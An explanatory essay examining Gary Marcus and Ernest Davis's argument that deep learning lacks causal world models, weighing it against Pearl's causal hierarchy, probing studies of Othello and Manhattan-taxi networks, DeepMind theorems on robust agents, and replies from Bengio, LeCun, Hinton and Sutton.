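# Gary Marcus and the neurosymbolic critics on causal understanding in AI

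## What the critics mean by causal understanding

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is a long-standing critic of deep learning, the dominant way of building artificial intelligence. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on data by adjusting their numerical weights. Marcus often writes with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university who specialises in common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rely on and rarely write down. They argue that neural networks trained this way learn which things occur together without learning what causes what, and so fail when the world stops resembling the training data. Marcus and Davis want researchers to combine neural networks with the rules and structured records of older AI programs.

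Marcus and Davis wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) for both general readers and researchers. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, they said they wanted to describe what AI could really do at the time and to argue that deep learning is inherently limited, so that anything like human-level intelligence will need a different approach. That approach centres on "deep understanding". According to Trujillo (2023), in *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, they define this as the ability to reason about cause and effect among many things in a constantly changing world. Trujillo also complains that the book's formula reads like a "wish list", because it names what machines ought to have without showing how to get there.

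In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a research programme in four parts: hybrid systems, a large store of knowledge, tools for reasoning, and internal models of the situation. He drew many of his examples from the errors of GPT-2, an early language model. His goal was "robust" AI. A robust system has to apply what it knows reliably across a wide range of problems and carry what it learns in one setting over to another, as one would expect of an ordinary adult, but it need not be superhuman.

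Causality is one item on a longer list of what the critics find missing. The recipe in *Rebooting AI* starts with time, space, causality, physical objects and people, and Marcus and Davis use examples from all of these. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, an essay for the New York Times, Marcus and Davis (2019) asked Google whether George Washington owned a computer, a question whose answer depends on dates. They also pointed out that a photo of two Siamese cats is unremarkable but a photo of two Derek Jeters is a fake, and recognizing this requires knowing that Jeter is one individual. Only their cheese grater example is squarely about causes, since it concerns how a child who has never seen a grater can work out why the holes have sharp edges. Marcus gave another causal example in an interview in The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*,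 where he said that labelling a picture of an elephant is different from reasoning about what would happen if you let an angry one loose in Times Square.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The elephant question is about the effect of an action. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose work Marcus relies on, developed much of the exact account of what it takes to answer such questions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association, or "seeing", are about what you can infer from an observation, as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. Questions of intervention, or "doing", are about what happens if you change something yourself, such as whether your headache will go if you take aspirin. Counterfactual questions, or "imagining",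 are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether your headache would have stopped without the aspirin.

A barometer shows how far apart the answers can lie. Suppose that air pressure is low on 30% of days. It storms on 80% of the low-pressure days and on 5% of the others, and the barometer reads low exactly when the pressure is low. Someone who sees a low reading should therefore expect a storm with a probability of 80%:

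P(storm | needle low) = 0.8

Now suppose that someone picks a day without looking at the weather and forces the needle down by hand. The needle no longer carries any news about the pressure, which is low with the usual probability of 30%. Pearl writes *do* for a value that someone sets from outside:

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

So the chance of a storm is 27.5%, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer. The example is old in philosophy, and *Simplifying Causality* (2022) uses it to argue against the idea that a cause is simply whatever regularly comes before an effect. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a version in which a dog can press on the barometer. A diagram of the case has one arrow from air pressure to the needle and another from air pressure to the weather. The dog's press removes only the arrow to the needle.

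A learning system cannot read the 27.5% off a weather log, however long the log is. A log of needle readings and storms would look exactly the same in a world where the needle made the weather, and in that world forcing the needle down would bring a storm 80% of the time. Adding pressure to the log does not help, because needle and pressure always move together, so the log contains no days with a low needle and high pressure. The 5% that the sum uses for such days rests on the assumption that pressure affects the weather and the needle does not. That assumption is a causal model, a representation of what produces what, from which one can work out the effects of actions. Without it, one would have to run an experiment, forcing needles down and recording whether storms follow.

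Answering a counterfactual question takes still more knowledge. Suppose the needle read low yesterday and there was a storm. Would the storm have come if someone had held the needle up? It certainly would have, because the needle has no influence on the weather. The probability is therefore 100%, whereas holding the needle up on a day about which one knows nothing leaves the chance of a storm at 27.5%. An experiment alone could not establish that yesterday's storm would still have come. If someone forced the needle up on some days and down on others, storms would occur 27.5% of the time either way. That result fits a needle that does nothing, but it also fits one that prevents storms on some days and causes them on equally many others. Ruling out the second possibility requires knowing the mechanism, since nobody can run yesterday again.

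Pearl concludes that answering questions at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. He puts deep learning at the bottom, beside ordinary curve-fitting, because he argues that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever the objective. He adds that robustness, the ability to keep working when circumstances differ from those of training, requires a causal model of the environment. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses a version of the hierarchy. It places supervised and unsupervised learning under seeing, but puts multi-armed bandits, algorithms that learn by trying actions and watching the results, under doing. A learner is therefore limited by the kind of information it gets and the assumptions it brings, and the barometer argument applies whether or not the learner is a neural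 network.

### World models, explicit and implicit

Marcus asks for world models as well as causal models, and he has come to put more weight on world models. His June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defines a world model, which he also calls a cognitive model, as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities within some slice of the world. In his examples, a chess program records which piece is on which square and updates the record after every move, and a video game tracks where the characters are and what they carry. An ant wandering from its nest keeps a running estimate of its position so that it can walk straight home. A reader of the children's story *Farmer Boy* builds up a picture of the boy Almanzo, a wallet, and a Mr Thompson who shouts and slaps his pockets.

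Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says its meaning "remains surprisingly ambiguous" and lists learned simulators and video generators among the things called world models. Marcus addresses one such sense in a footnote to his essay, where he discusses a paper from Google DeepMind. He appears to have in mind the definition in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which is any sufficiently close approximation of the environment's transition function, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that the next state is *s′* given the current state *s* and the action *a*. A world model in this sense must correctly predict the results of actions, but it doesn't need an entry for Almanzo or the wallet.

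Marcus writes that his intuition is that transition functions are not enough for general intelligence, and that he means something closer to a physics engine, the part of a game that stores particular objects and computes how they move. But he grants in a footnote that "state" is an open notion, and that a broad enough reading of it might cover any sort of model. This is a significant concession, because if a state can include people, wallets and their locations, a transition function can contain everything Marcus asks for, and the remaining dispute is about the form in which a system stores it.

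The two definitions also differ in what they imply about causality. Marcus himself gives the example of a database of names and addresses, which fully meets his definition of a world model but contains nothing about causes. A transition function that covers the barometer and includes forcing its needle down as an action correctly predicts that this will not change the weather. The function is therefore a causal model at Pearl's level of doing, even if nobody can find a representation of the barometer in it, though predicting next states is generally not enough to settle counterfactuals. A chatbot that loses track of the pieces in a chess game has shown a fault in its record of the world, but this does not establish that it also misunderstands causes. Marcus does not always distinguish the two problems.

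An explicit model is one stored in a form that a person can point to and edit, like the chess program's board. An implicit model is spread over a network's weights and activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. Large language models (LLMs) are networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. Marcus's main complaint about them is that they have no explicit models. Nobody can find the place in an LLM that holds everything about Mr Thompson, or the procedure that revises it. This follows almost directly from how engineers build LLMs. But in the same essay Marcus also makes the far bolder claim that LLMs never form proper world models of anything, which is an empirical claim about implicit models as well.

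### Symbols and hybrids

Marcus prefers to make models explicit through symbol manipulation, which ordinary programs and formal logic use. He breaks it down into variables, instances, bindings and operations. In *y* = *x* + 2, *x* and *y* are variables and addition is the operation. Setting *x* to 3 binds that variable to an instance. The rule holds for every number, including those the program has never processed. Marcus thinks much causal knowledge takes the same form. If you break a bottle that contains a liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, and this is true of any bottle and any liquid. Symbol manipulation can also keep records of individuals and update them over time, as his world models require. He wants hybrids because, he says, symbol manipulation lacks a satisfactory way of learning.

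A neurosymbolic system, or hybrid, combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes a range of designs. At one end, a network and a symbolic program run as separate modules and pass results to each other. At the other, researchers translate logical rules into the network's weights, or into the penalty that the network learns to minimise. Marcus's example of a hybrid that already works is Stockfish, the leading chess program. Ordinary code generates the legal moves from an explicit representation of the board and searches through them, and a neural network evaluates the resulting positions.

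### The argument in four premises

Marcus and Davis never set their case out as a formal argument, but it comes apart into four premises.

1. Robust intelligence needs causal world models. A system that can cope with unfamiliar circumstances has to keep track of the things around it and know what produces what.
2. Deep learning systems lack such models. They have statistical associations, which serve well enough near the training data and fail unpredictably away from it.
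3. Supplying the models takes symbol manipulation and innate priors, meaning structure or knowledge that designers put into a system before it learns. Marcus expects machines to learn most of what they know, but wants them to start with frameworks for time, space and causality.
4. Systems without causal world models are unsafe, because a machine that can only calculate correlations has no concept of harm.

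Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. They might agree that robust intelligence needs causal models but hold that neural networks already have them implicitly. Or they might agree that the networks lack causal models but expect better training to supply them without built-in symbols. The safety premise also needs separate support, since a system can be unreliable without being dangerous, and Marcus says that reliability does not guarantee trustworthiness.

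Different critics hold different parts of this case. Pearl argues that causal models are necessary and judged in 2018 that learning machines lacked them, but his remedy is the mathematics of causal diagrams and equations. Garcez and Lamb side with Marcus on hybrids. They fault Pearl for treating all machine learning as deep learning, and argue that a neurosymbolic or purely symbolic learner should be able to reach all three of Pearl's levels. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues call building causal models the hallmark of human-level learning, but leave open whether infants are born with their grasp of objects and minds or learn it early. They also allow that future neural networks may acquire causal reasoning, either by design or through learning.

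## Whether neural networks already have causal models

### The wrong answers of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus first supported the second premise, that deep learning systems lack causal models, with wrong answers from GPT-2. He gave it the beginnings of sentences to complete. In one completion, the water from a broken glass bottle would probably "roll". In another, it flowed out with a splashing noise, which is right. For lighting a fire, GPT-2 listed a match and a lighter, but also a dry cotton ball to cover the fuse. It placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's "at my mom's house", and in its completion about a raccoon in a skunk costume, the raccoon would be a skunk. Only the bottle and fire examples are about causes. The clothes example tests whether a system keeps track of where things are, and the raccoon example tests whether it treats a disguise as changing what an animal is.

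OpenAI's next network, GPT-3, was about a hundred times larger. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published 157 runs and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the questions to be hard and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly.

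GPT-3's individual answers are more useful. In one story, you pour a teaspoon of something into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. In GPT-3's most probable continuation, you ended up in hospital if the ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died if it was grape juice. Changing only the ingredient is a small experiment on the network, and the result favours Marcus. The story's ominous tone seems to have determined the ending regardless of the ingredient, so GPT-3 deserves little credit for its right answer about bleach.

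Marcus went further and inferred from such patchy answers that the networks had no model of the world at all. But patchy answers could also come from a partial model, which covers bleach but not lotion, or from a decent model that the network often fails to use. Some errors are due to chance, because at the usual settings the software picks each word partly at random. Marcus anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. He allowed that "hair-splitters" might point to internal states that loosely correspond to a model, but replied that poor transfer to new circumstances undermines any strong claim of that kind. This is a good argument against a reliable model, but it doesn't rule out a partial one.

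### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried Marcus's old questions on a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. Of six that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed, he gave it 4.5. It now correctly answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's, but it wrongly said that a broken bottle that had lost all its water still held a third of a litre. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI had not simply patched Marcus's examples.

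In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They reran 80 questions and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50% against 45% two years earlier. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five. The objection is sound, because a system that got every question right half the time by luck would seem to fix half its errors when retested on them. But Davis and Marcus's own questions were biased against GPT-3, because they had kept the ones that an early version got wrong. Neither set of questions measures how much GPT-3 understood in general.

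In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up. He credited the gains to larger collections of text and saw no reason to think the underlying lack of cognitive models had been fixed. Alexander answered that world-modelling comes in degrees. He had put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, yet nobody thinks she lacks a part of the brain that adults have. He was close to 50-50 on whether pattern-matching grows into world-modelling as networks get bigger, and complained that Marcus treated the question as settled. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that he had offered evidence, not proof. He put the chance that AI will need symbol manipulation at 80%.

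More right answers can hardly refute Marcus's position, because he can attribute any number of them to more data. He did say he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT that was "just bigger" could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. But developers soon began adding tools and training for reasoning, so a success by a current system would not meet his condition. Researchers could better test the second premise by looking for a causal model inside the network, or by checking whether its performance holds up when they systematically change the circumstances.

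### Looking inside the networks

The best-known search for an internal model used Othello, a board game in which each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the network learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's activations, and could reconstruct the board from their output.

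A probe can pick up information that the network itself never uses. So the researchers also edited the activations to represent a different position, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In Pearl's terms, reading the board is seeing and editing it is doing, and only the edit shows that the internal board affects the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that simple addition is enough to edit it:

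*h* → *h* + γ*w*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the direction that stands for a feature such as "this square is mine", and γ sets the strength of the edit. *MetaOthello* (2026) used the same edit on networks trained on several variants of the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the search for a board representation in seven language models and found one in all of them. Marcus called the original finding the only solid result of its kind he had seen. The finding refutes the claim that training on sequences never produces a world model, although Othello is a tiny closed world.

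The most damaging evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues argue that this proves little, and give the example of a game like Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

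They therefore tested whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a true map would score 1. Those trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 or less, and one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. When the researchers rebuilt a street map from the wandering network's directions, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. The networks also performed poorly on detours. The one trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time, but this fell to 66% when the researchers forced a turn it rated unlikely at 1% of steps, and to 6% when they did so at 10% of steps.

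Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the wandering network and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited those activations to "teleport" the taxi to another intersection, the network chose the correct next turn from there in most trials for 94% of the intersections they could test. The network gave bad directions because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form and confuses them on long, strange journeys. When the researchers kept reinforcing the taxi's true position, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

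In this case it was wrong to infer from erratic behaviour that the network had no model. It had a map of the streets but sometimes lost track of its position. Marcus can still object that a map is of limited use to a network that gets lost, and his definition of a world model does require stability. But correcting this fault may take a quite different change from the one needed if the map were missing. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, and Beckmann and colleagues found that a network trained this way encoded the streets best of all.

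In the networks trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could read fewer than a fifth of the intersections to the same standard, so the original verdict largely stands for those networks. Vafa and colleagues found the same split in Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. Pearl's account suggests that random moves help because they work rather like an experiment, showing what follows from choices that sensible drivers and expert players would not make.

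An experiment on planetary orbits came closer to Marcus's complaint about causes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets, which it learned to predict very accurately. They then trained it further on a little information about forces to see how it would extrapolate. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, its predictions should have matched his law of gravity, but the law recovered from them was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and Newton, who explained them. The network had learned a good transition function for undisturbed planets without learning what moves them. Its training didn't require it to learn the causes, because the data included no interventions on the planets' motion.

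### What reliable performance implies

Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern what a system must have learned if it performs well. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the first in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). To return to the barometer from the previous section, suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth carrying when the chance of a storm exceeds 50%. On an ordinary day with a low needle, the chance is 80%, so the agent should take the umbrella. If someone has forced the needle down, the chance is 27.5%, so the agent should leave the umbrella at home. An agent that gets both cases right shows that it does not treat the needle as a cause of storms. One can also work out the probabilities by mixing many such changes in different proportions and noting where the agent's choice flips.

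Richens and Everitt showed that an agent which chooses optimally under all such changes has, in effect, learned the causal model of everything that affects its success. If it falls slightly short of optimal, its choices yield an approximate model. The result depends on the strong assumptions that someone tells the agent what has changed, that the best choice depends on the circumstances, and that the agent's decision does not alter the things it is predicting, as carrying an umbrella does not alter the weather.

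The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues drops that last condition and covers agents that pursue goals over many steps. One can offer such an agent a choice between two goals, such as winning at most 30 of 100 lever pulls or winning more than 30. Its choice shows which result it treats as more likely, and raising the number until the choice flips reveals its estimate of the lever's win rate. An agent that succeeds at enough long goals must therefore contain an accurate transition function, though an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully and whose rules never change.

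These results support the critics' first premise by proving, under these assumptions, that robust intelligence needs causal models. They also weaken the second premise, because neither proof depends on whether the agent uses symbols or a neural network. Any network that copes with enough changed conditions must therefore have a causal model, whether or not anyone can find it. To argue that networks lack causal models, Marcus has to show that they fail when conditions change, rather than point to how engineers build them. Even a network that fails might have a partial causal model, since the theorems don't rule this out.

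### Chess and causal questions

Chess is Marcus's favourite example of such failure. In June 2025 he argued that language models get through the opening by repeating familiar sequences, then lose track of the board because by the middle of the game there are too many possible positions to have memorised. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, but made that move in a game. The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, at the time one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus took chess as typical, and so claimed that language models never form proper world models.

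That claim was already too broad. Beckmann and colleagues list Adam Karvonen's 2024 study of a language model trained to play chess among those that had found an internal representation of the world. But general-purpose chatbots were still struggling to make legal chess moves in July 2026. According to the chatbot Claude's summary of *ChessBench* (2026), 8% of the moves by Anthropic's Claude Opus were legal, rising to 73% when it received a list of the legal moves. The increase fits Marcus's diagnosis. Yet a player with the list doesn't need a picture of the board to choose a legal move, so the remaining 27% must have another explanation, such as ignoring the list or writing moves down wrongly. The same fault may also explain some of the illegal moves made without the list.

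Illegal moves are mainly failures to keep track of the game, but researchers have tested language models directly on Pearl's kinds of causal question. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two things was the cause in 97% of cases and correctly answered 92% of a set of everyday counterfactual questions. Many of those answers are in books, however, so GPT-4 may have recalled them. In *CLadder* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tried to exclude recall by using problems, some about invented things, that give the causal relations and probabilities and ask for a calculation. GPT-4 got 62% of these yes-or-no questions right, and 70% when the researchers led it through the steps.

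Results from 2025 were still mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Hanna Dettki and colleagues gave people and language models the same problems about an effect with two possible causes, and the better models often came closer to the correct probabilities than the people did. But on *CounterBench*, a set of formal counterfactual problems, most models did about as well as guessing. The strongest recent evidence is about learning from one's own actions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes a finding by the organisation ARC Prize that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover by playing. ARC Prize also found that it did this by writing itself compact models of each game. Marcus called the advance impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability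 is.

Pearl's hierarchy does not rule out such progress. The text a language model learns from includes reports of experiments and explanations of mechanisms, so the model is not limited to passive observations. A system that plays games like those of ARC-AGI-3 can also run its own experiments. Neural networks have some causal models, though these vary in quality and the networks often use them unreliably, so the evidence no longer supports a flat statement that they have none.

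### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has bet money on a broader version of the question. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Ten separate specialised systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

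Three of the tasks test world models fairly directly. An AI must follow a new film and explain its twists and the characters' motives, do the same for a new novel, and master the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two others, writing biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything, require accurate facts, but a system could get many of those right by checking sources. Software could check much of the work in two more, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. The last three are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

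Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. An AI that failed only the three prize-level tasks would lose him the bet but pass all the tests that bear most directly on world models, so a win for Marcus would not by itself confirm the second premise. Early forecasters on Metaculus seem to have recognized this. They gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and on a related question they gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030.

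On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges do not have to rule until after the end of 2027. His claim looks weakest on the proof task, where progress has been fast. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, but the bet covers almost any new game, and the ARC-AGI-3 games were short puzzles built for a test.

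## Whether causal knowledge must be symbolic and partly built in

The critics' third premise, that reliable causal models require symbol manipulation and innate priors, combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that symbols are useful to an AI system. The second is that designers must build the symbols in, which is false if a network can learn to use them. The third is that a system needs innate priors about causes, which could be true even of a system without symbols. Marcus and his opponents often fail to address each other's arguments because he is defending the first claim while they are attacking the second.

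### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's simplest argument for symbols concerns copying rather than causation. He describes a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, that learns to return whatever four-digit binary number it receives. The training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The trained network can copy new even numbers such as 1110, but when it receives 1111, it typically returns 1110.

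This happens because each output digit has its own weights, and training adjusts those weights only to reduce the errors in that digit. The right answer for the last digit was always 0 in training, so the network learned to put 0 there regardless of the input. Nothing it learned about copying 1s in the other positions carried over to the last one. Marcus reports that adding layers made no difference in his 1998 experiments.

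A programmer would avoid the problem with a variable:

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for every position *i*

Here *x*ᵢ is a digit of the input and *y*ᵢ is the matching digit of the output. Since *i* can stand for any position, the rule covers the last digit too, even if nobody has run the program on an odd number.

However, the training examples fit "copy three digits, then write 0" just as well as they fit plain copying. People choose plain copying because they assume that every position works the same way, and designers can build that assumption into a neural network. If one small set of weights handles all four positions, the network learns from the first three digits that 0 gives 0 and 1 gives 1, and it applies the same rule to the last digit. Convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, share weights in this way, and the transformers behind LLMs reuse the same weights at every position in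 a text.

Marcus accepts that failures like this depend on how the network is set up, and he praises convolution as an innate prior that has proved useful. The copying example is therefore better evidence for built-in structure than for symbols. Marcus could reply that shared weights function as a variable. He writes that if a successful network's parts matched those of symbol manipulation, this would be a victory for both sides. That is reasonable, but it means that refuting him would require both a successful network and evidence that nothing inside it works like a variable.

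Marcus thinks that causal rules, such as his one about broken bottles, have to stretch beyond experience in the same way.

### The 2020 proposal and the kettle

In 2020 Marcus proposed combining a hybrid architecture with reasoning, cognitive models and a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. The system would use reasoning to infer facts it had never stored.

Marcus gives an example that requires knowledge, reasoning and a cognitive model. At noon, a child is alone in a room with a closed jar that holds a cookie. Five minutes later, the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. A cognitive model would record the child, the jar and the cookie at both times. If the system also had knowledge of how jars work and what children like, it could infer that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. It could also infer that the order of the last two steps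 is unknown.

For the store of knowledge, Marcus used logical axioms about containers that he, Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue had written in 2017. He applied them to address why the water in a kettle with its lid on can come out only through the spout, a question that GPT-2 got wrong. One can derive the answer roughly as follows.

1. The water starts in the cavity inside the kettle. Things move continuously through space, so the water has to cross the edge of the cavity to get out.
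2. The kettle's body and lid surround the cavity everywhere except at the spout.
3. Two separate things cannot occupy the same space, so the water cannot pass through the body or the lid.
4. A quantity of liquid can take any shape that has the right volume, so the water can narrow to fit through the spout.

The water can therefore leave only through the spout, if the lid fits tightly and nothing leaks. None of the axioms mentions kettles, so a robot that had them could work out how to use a kettle with a hidden spout. It could also predict the effects of interventions, for example that plugging the spout would leave the water no way out, or that drilling a hole in the side would give it a new one.

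Most of this derivation is geometry, and Davis and Marcus have warned against reducing understanding to causes. *Causal generative models are just a start* (Davis and Marcus, 2017) responded to a paper by Lake, Ullman and colleagues that called causal models the hallmark of human-level learning. A causal generative model represents how the things we observe come about, such as how objects and light produce an image. Davis and Marcus replied that vision also draws on geometric and other knowledge, and that people often understand one another without a detailed model of what produces behaviour. They also argued that a physical model can be a set of constraints instead of a simulation. The kettle derivation is an example, since it requires neither simulating the water's flow nor knowing how much water there is. In 2025 Marcus compared his preferred world models to a physics engine, which is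 a simulator, so he has either changed his emphasis or was thinking only of the engine's record of objects.

The proposal largely leaves open where the axioms would come from. Marcus suggested that a few might be innate and a system might learn the rest, but conceded that he knew of no system that could learn axioms of this sort. Writing them by hand has gone badly. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to put common sense into formal logic. Marcus admits that it took thousands of person-years and that most people who know of it regard it as a failure. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* know and expect, but only after people had translated the plot into logic.

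### The replies of Bengio, LeCun, Hinton and Sutton

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, debated Marcus in December 2019. Bengio accepted convolution as a prior because it takes only "three lines of code", but he worried about adding priors that need much more information. He also hoped that networks could learn causes from how data change when circumstances change.

The barometer shows how this could work. Suppose people start forcing the needle down on a random half of all days. The chance of a storm when the needle is low drops from 80% to about 40%, while the chance when the pressure is low stays at 80%. A learner that treated the needle as the cause of storms has to revise its forecasts, while one that treated the pressure as the cause only has to revise what it knows about the needle. Over many such changes, the model that needs the fewest revisions is probably the causal one.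 This is a strong reply because it suggests a way to learn causal structure without starting from a detailed theory of causes.

Marcus was sympathetic but guessed that the method would still need innate constraints on how a system represents causal knowledge. He also thought it was a mistake to count bits of prior knowledge. Most of the human genome plays some part in building the brain, and computers have gigabytes of memory, so he thought designers should look for the priors that help learning most instead of trying to use as few as possible. After the debate, Bengio bet that deep learning would achieve something like symbolic computation by very different means. By 2022, as Marcus noted in the magazine Noema, Bengio was trying to get networks to reason deliberately. A world model is central to Bengio's more recent proposal for safer AI, which the next section covers.

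In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that symbol use is learned. People invented symbols to coordinate with one another, and children learn to use them. On their view, an animal or a machine gets its common sense from a world model that it learns by predicting what will happen, and most thinking consists of simulating possible outcomes. They thought a built-in symbol module would force all reasoning through a needless bottleneck and be hard to train. Networks learn by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, but a strict logical rule doesn't allow tiny changes, because a statement is either true or false. They added that deep learning had overcome the many limits critics had previously announced.

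Marcus replied in Noema that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He said that symbol manipulation could be learned, although he had called this unlikely in 2001, and that symbols don't rule out gradual training. *Logic tensor networks*, for instance, give statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. But he insisted that something has to be innate, because a system with no learning device could never learn. This is true, but LeCun can accept it. Marcus pointed out that LeCun's own blueprint for AI has six built-in modules, including one hard-wired to register discomfort.

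Marcus's evidence that symbols may be innate comes partly from his experiments with seven-month-old infants. After hearing sequences such as "la ta ta", the infants recognised the same pattern in completely new syllables. This suggests an early ability to generalise abstract patterns, but it doesn't show that infants start with a framework for causality. LeCun is still not persuaded by hybrid systems. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in Nature in November 2025, reports his view that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

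Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, has been more dismissive. He compared studying hybrids to working on petrol engines when electric ones are available. According to Browning and LeCun, he argues that a machine should use symbols correctly in the world and can learn to do this without containing any symbols itself. Marcus complained that Hinton had written nothing lengthy in recent years about why he objected to hybrids. In November 2020 Hinton still held that deep learning would "be able to do everything".

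In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton objected that throughout the history of AI, researchers have built human knowledge into their systems, and general methods that use more computation have overtaken them. He argued that hand-built knowledge can help at first, but that it complicates a system and makes it harder to benefit from faster computers. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples, such as board games and speech recognition, are closed problems, whereas common sense is open-ended. His example of an open-ended problem was the one faced by the Apollo 13 astronauts, who had to improvise an air filter before they ran out of air.

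That answer was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Language is one of the most open-ended problems, and LLMs now handle it far better than Cyc, though nobody wrote down the facts of everyday life for them. In 2025 Sutton told Nature that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". This is a good argument against writing axioms by hand, but a weaker one against symbols that a system learns to write for itself.

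### What counts as a hybrid

By 2025, the leading AI products combined neural networks with other software. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus pointed out that OpenAI's o3 could write Python programs and run them using ordinary software. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, had already called such a combination obviously neurosymbolic. Marcus also cited results for xAI's Grok 4, which did much better on a difficult exam when it could use tools. He conceded that attaching a code interpreter to an LLM was probably not enough. The network still writes the code, which can be wrong on unfamiliar problems.

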